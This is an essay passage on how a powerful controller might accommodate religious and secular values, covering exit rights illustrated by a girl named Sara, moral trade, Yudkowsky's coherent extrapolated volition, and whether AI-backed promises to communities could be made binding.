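Suppose a controller allows self-governing communities, and a girl called Sara grows up in a strict religious one. By law, anyone over 16 may leave, and a bus to the city stops outside the village every day, but Sara has never thought of taking it. She left school at 13, speaks little of the city's language and owns nothing. Her parents, whom she loves, have taught her that people outside are damned, and they would mourn her as dead if she left. At 17 she will marry a man they have chosen.

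Kukathas would say that Sara is free to leave because nobody would stop her, even if leaving would be very hard. He has a point about the hardship, since leaving any close family is painful. But Sara also knows almost nothing about the life she would be leaving for, so she can't compare it with her own.

According to the summary of Kukathas's *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013), a right of exit depends on the group, the society outside and the position of the person who wants to leave. A controller could improve all three by requiring schooling until 18, teaching Sara the city's language, raising the marriage age and giving anyone who leaves a home and an income. Money can matter a great deal. Hutterites, a Christian group, own everything in common, and in 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused two men a share of the property of the colony that had expelled them.

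Sara's parents might not mind the income but would probably object to the schooling, especially if it presented their faith as one option among many. The community might also shrink or change a good deal if its children knew more about the outside world.

A reply to Okin in Boston Review describes a common compromise it calls the "asymmetry thesis". Liberal states usually apply ordinary criminal and civil law to religious institutions, but hesitate to apply laws against sex discrimination to them. A church may refuse to ordain a woman, for example, but may not beat her as part of a ceremony. This rule would protect Sara from violence, but it might do nothing about an education that prepares her only for marriage.

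In *Varied Moral World*, the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh considers it impractical and dangerous to require minorities to make the reforms Okin wants before they receive any group rights. He also warns that outsiders can misread what they see. He writes that several Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands freely wore the hijab, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wanted to be treated. Sara too may be content, and if few people left her village, that wouldn't show whether people there were happy or afraid. But the girls in Parekh's example attended ordinary schools and knew other ways of life, so their choice is better evidence of what they wanted.

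Rescuing children by force can also go wrong. In 2008, after allegations of forced underage marriage, Texas officials removed 439 children and young women from a polygamous sect's ranch. Some of the women objected, and within two months the state's supreme court ruled that the officials had gone too far.

Self-governing communities could therefore satisfy many adults on both sides, if those adults care mainly about their own lives. But any rule on Sara's schooling would disappoint either her parents or the permissive people who worry about her.

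### Trades between people with different morals

Ord (2015) opens *Moral Trade* with an example of two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about farm animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor. Paul agrees to stop eating meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other cares about a lot, and both think the world is better for it. Ord calls such exchanges moral trade because they are possible only if the parties' moral views differ.

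Even opponents on abortion could make such a trade. Suppose two people each plan to give $1,000, one to a campaign against abortion and the other to a campaign for abortion rights. The donations would largely cancel out, so both might prefer to give the $2,000 to a hospital for mothers and babies. The deal can work even if each donor thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the opposing one. Each would then see the two donations as worth a net $500 to their own side, and would gain from the deal if a dollar for the hospital did more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

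In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which most people turn our galaxy into a utopia by ordinary standards, while a minority that wants as much total wellbeing as possible gets all the other galaxies. Both groups could then get nearly everything they want.

A traditional and a permissive party could make a similar deal. Suppose the traditional party cares mainly about Earth, with its holy places and ancestral graves, and gives it 80 points out of 100. The permissive party wants room for new ways of life, so it gives 80 points to the rest of space and 20 to Earth. If they can't agree, each gets half of both.

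| Outcome | Value to traditional party | Value to permissive party |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 50 |
| Traditional party gets Earth, permissive party gets space | 80 | 80 |

*Invented numbers.*

Both gain 30 points, although neither has changed its mind about God or marriage.

Now suppose that the traditional party wants everyone to live by its norms, wherever they are, and that 80% of future people will live in space. Space is then worth 80 points to this party too, and Earth only 20. The deal in the table would give it 20 points, so it would refuse. No other division would help both parties either. If the traditional party gets a share *e* of Earth and *s* of space, the values are:

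traditional party = 20e + 80s

permissive party = 20(1 − e) + 80(1 − s) = 100 − traditional party's value

Each party can now gain only what the other loses. The gains and losses cancel exactly because of the numbers chosen, and with slightly different numbers a small deal might still be possible. The parties could also trade over something else, as the two donors did. But the large gains are gone, because both parties now want the same thing for opposite purposes.

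MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar point about religion. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, each may find it easier to trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, than with each other. Some goods can be combined to satisfy two moral views at once, as in a society that is both very happy and very wise, but Annie and Bob can't combine the worship of their two gods. Two devout parties could therefore find it harder to reach a deal than a devout party and a secular one.

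### What a compromise needs

MacAskill and Moorhouse think compromise works best when the parties value different places or resources, or can get most of what they want from the same ones. Some views can also be satisfied with few resources. A community that only wants to live by its own rules in its own valley could have a nearly perfect future while taking almost nothing from anyone else, but a group that wants all of humanity to obey God would not be satisfied with a small share of the world.

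The parties also need a way to make binding promises, which very advanced AI might provide. And they need some protection against majority rule, because a majority could ban something that matters little to its members but a great deal to a minority.

Concentrated power is another obstacle, because what people accept in a negotiation depends on what would happen without an agreement. In the example, no deal meant an equal split. If the permissive party were a controller, it could take all 100 points without a deal and leave the traditional party with none. The traditional party would then have little to offer. A controller might still be generous because it valued fairness or other people's happiness, but the weaker side would have no power to demand this.

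Threats could undo much of the benefit of trade. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob would be better off if Alice had never existed. Religious people could be especially vulnerable, because an unbeliever would lose little by threatening a shrine or a scripture.

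A footnote in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), the series that includes the essay, gives an example in which people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats. If good and bad outcomes count equally, the value of the future falls from 100 to 98, because 1 point of good is replaced by 1 point of bad. If bad outcomes count 100 times as much, the value falls to −1 (99 − 100), which is slightly worse than nothing. The authors say they haven't looked into threats in depth, and they doubt everyone could agree on laws that reliably prevent them.

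Moral trade can also reward bad behaviour. Ord notes that someone might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop. Similarly, a person with no interest in blasphemy might take it up so that believers will pay them to stop. A deal can also harm people who took no part in it. If a community's elders and a secular government had agreed to exchange territory for control over schools, Sara would have had no say.

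### Why agreement on health and wealth may not last

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that bargains would become unnecessary once a controller could provide plenty of health and wealth. Nearly everyone wants people to be healthy and prosperous, but partly as a means to other things, and people disagree about what those things are. A person who thinks only pleasure matters and one who thinks people should get what they want will both support curing malaria. Once such problems are solved, the first might want to fill the universe with bliss, while the second might find a life of nothing but bliss almost empty.

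Religious and secular people's aims could diverge in the same way. Both want hospitals, but with unlimited means a believer might devote most of the world's resources to worship, and an atheist might choose art or science. Secular people may also disagree deeply with one another. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a contributor contrasts people who think a great future must remain recognisably human with others who think it should be radically different. Both groups want to avoid a catastrophe caused by AI, but they may want very different things after that.

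Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their views might have developed differently if their community had been fully independent.

People have also done little sustained thinking about morality so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to walkers who start in one place and have each gone ten metres. The walkers are still close together but could be far apart after 100 miles. In a simple model where each person's views change at random, the average distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so 100 times as much reflection would put them ten times as far apart. Real reflection isn't random, and good arguments could bring people together, but the model shows why agreement today is weak evidence of agreement later.

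They also discuss whether values around the world are becoming more liberal. In a footnote, they cite Jackson and Medvedev's finding that countries' values have diverged, but say they "have not vetted this paper" and warn that the result may depend on which values researchers choose. Their main argument doesn't depend on this finding, because even if societies were becoming more alike today, they could still diverge once they had the means to pursue what they ultimately care about.

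### What people would want if they knew more

A controller might try to act on the views people would hold after learning and thinking more, rather than ask them to compromise on their present ones. The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known version in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He describes coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and were closer to the people we would like to be.

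Under Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI system would model people's minds and predict how their wishes would change as they learned, reasoned and talked with one another. It would then act where the predicted wishes agreed. Yudkowsky suggested requiring more agreement to bring about a particular future than to prevent one, and letting a strong, clear wish of 10% of people outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%. He later doubted that these rules belonged in the starting version, because he meant CEV to find out what system people would want next, not to be the final system.

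People with opposed values might agree to follow what all of humanity would want after reflection, because each side expects the result to favor its own values. Yudkowsky imagines unusually careful al-Qaeda programmers who want Islam to spread across the stars but worry about making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheist programmer. He would ignore an instruction to follow the Quran, but he might agree to follow humanity's reflective wishes. The al-Qaeda programmers can accept this too, because they expect that people who understood more would become Muslims, while the atheist expects that they would not.

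Religious believers and atheists can't both be right, and their agreement might not survive the result. Yudkowsky considers letting a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome of an AI project and either approve it or stop the project. But al-Qaeda programmers who foresaw a world of atheists might change the system, and an atheist who foresaw a world of mosques might be tempted to do the same.

Other people would reject the procedure from the start. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that some would accept only reflection that keeps certain beliefs fixed, including religious ones. They compare this to politicians choosing advisers to help carry out their views rather than question them. A believer can have reasons other than stubbornness for taking this position. Someone who thinks faith is a gift from God has no reason to expect a faster thinker to be closer to the truth, and may see the offer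 to reconsider God's existence for a million years as a temptation.

Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that human brains may be badly suited to philosophy, and that even great philosophers can barely do it. If so, better minds, such as superintelligent AI, might settle questions that have divided people for thousands of years. But even a correct answer might not persuade people who dislike it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that many people would find their own idealised selves alien and ignore their advice, a problem that Joe Carlsmith discusses in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021).

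They also cite an objection to the method itself from Carlsmith's essay. Someone has to decide how far a person's views may move, which arguments should count and how to resolve contradictions. One version of a devout woman might spend 50 years in a university library and lose her faith, while another spends them in a convent and becomes more certain. Both would have learned a great deal. If there is no objective fact about which kind of reflection is right, the woman's "true" wishes depend on which kind the designer chooses.

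Minorities would have no guaranteed rights either. Yudkowsky accepts that if 80% of people still wanted to exclude the other 20% after reflection, CEV might let them. He refuses to add a list of rights to CEV because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten wrong. An atheist might have to keep the Sabbath if most people's idealised selves wanted everyone to keep it, and a believer could lose the right to raise her children in her faith if most people's idealised selves opposed it.

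### Who could hold the controller to its promises

Victoria and Paul can check on each other, and either can end their deal if the other cheats. Strangers can deposit money and lose it if they break their word. Ord adds that the law can act as a "leviathan", an authority strong enough to punish anyone who breaks an agreement. But a controller would itself be the leviathan, so if it promised Sara's village self-government and then changed its mind, the villagers couldn't take it to an independent court or withhold anything it needed.

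A later ruler can break such a promise, as happened in France. King Henry IV's Edict of Nantes, which he declared "perpetual and irrevocable" in 1598, gave Protestants the right to worship in many places. His grandson Louis XIV revoked it in 1685 and forbade ordinary Protestants to leave the country, though roughly 200,000 escaped to places such as England, Prussia and the Dutch Republic. They would have had no foreign country to escape to if one controller had ruled everywhere.

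MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts "iron-clad". A controller might, for example, build an AI system that protects each community's borders and the right to leave, even against the controller's own orders. Yudkowsky proposes a similar limit on the programmers of CEV. They could switch the system off before its final launch but never steer it, and they would have no special power afterwards.

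If the controller can still alter or switch off such a system, then self-government, bargains and CEV each last only as long as the controller allows. If it can't, it has given up some of its control, and there may be no one who can correct a bad agreement. A rule that let parents take their daughters out of school at 13 could then still bind girls born a thousand years later.
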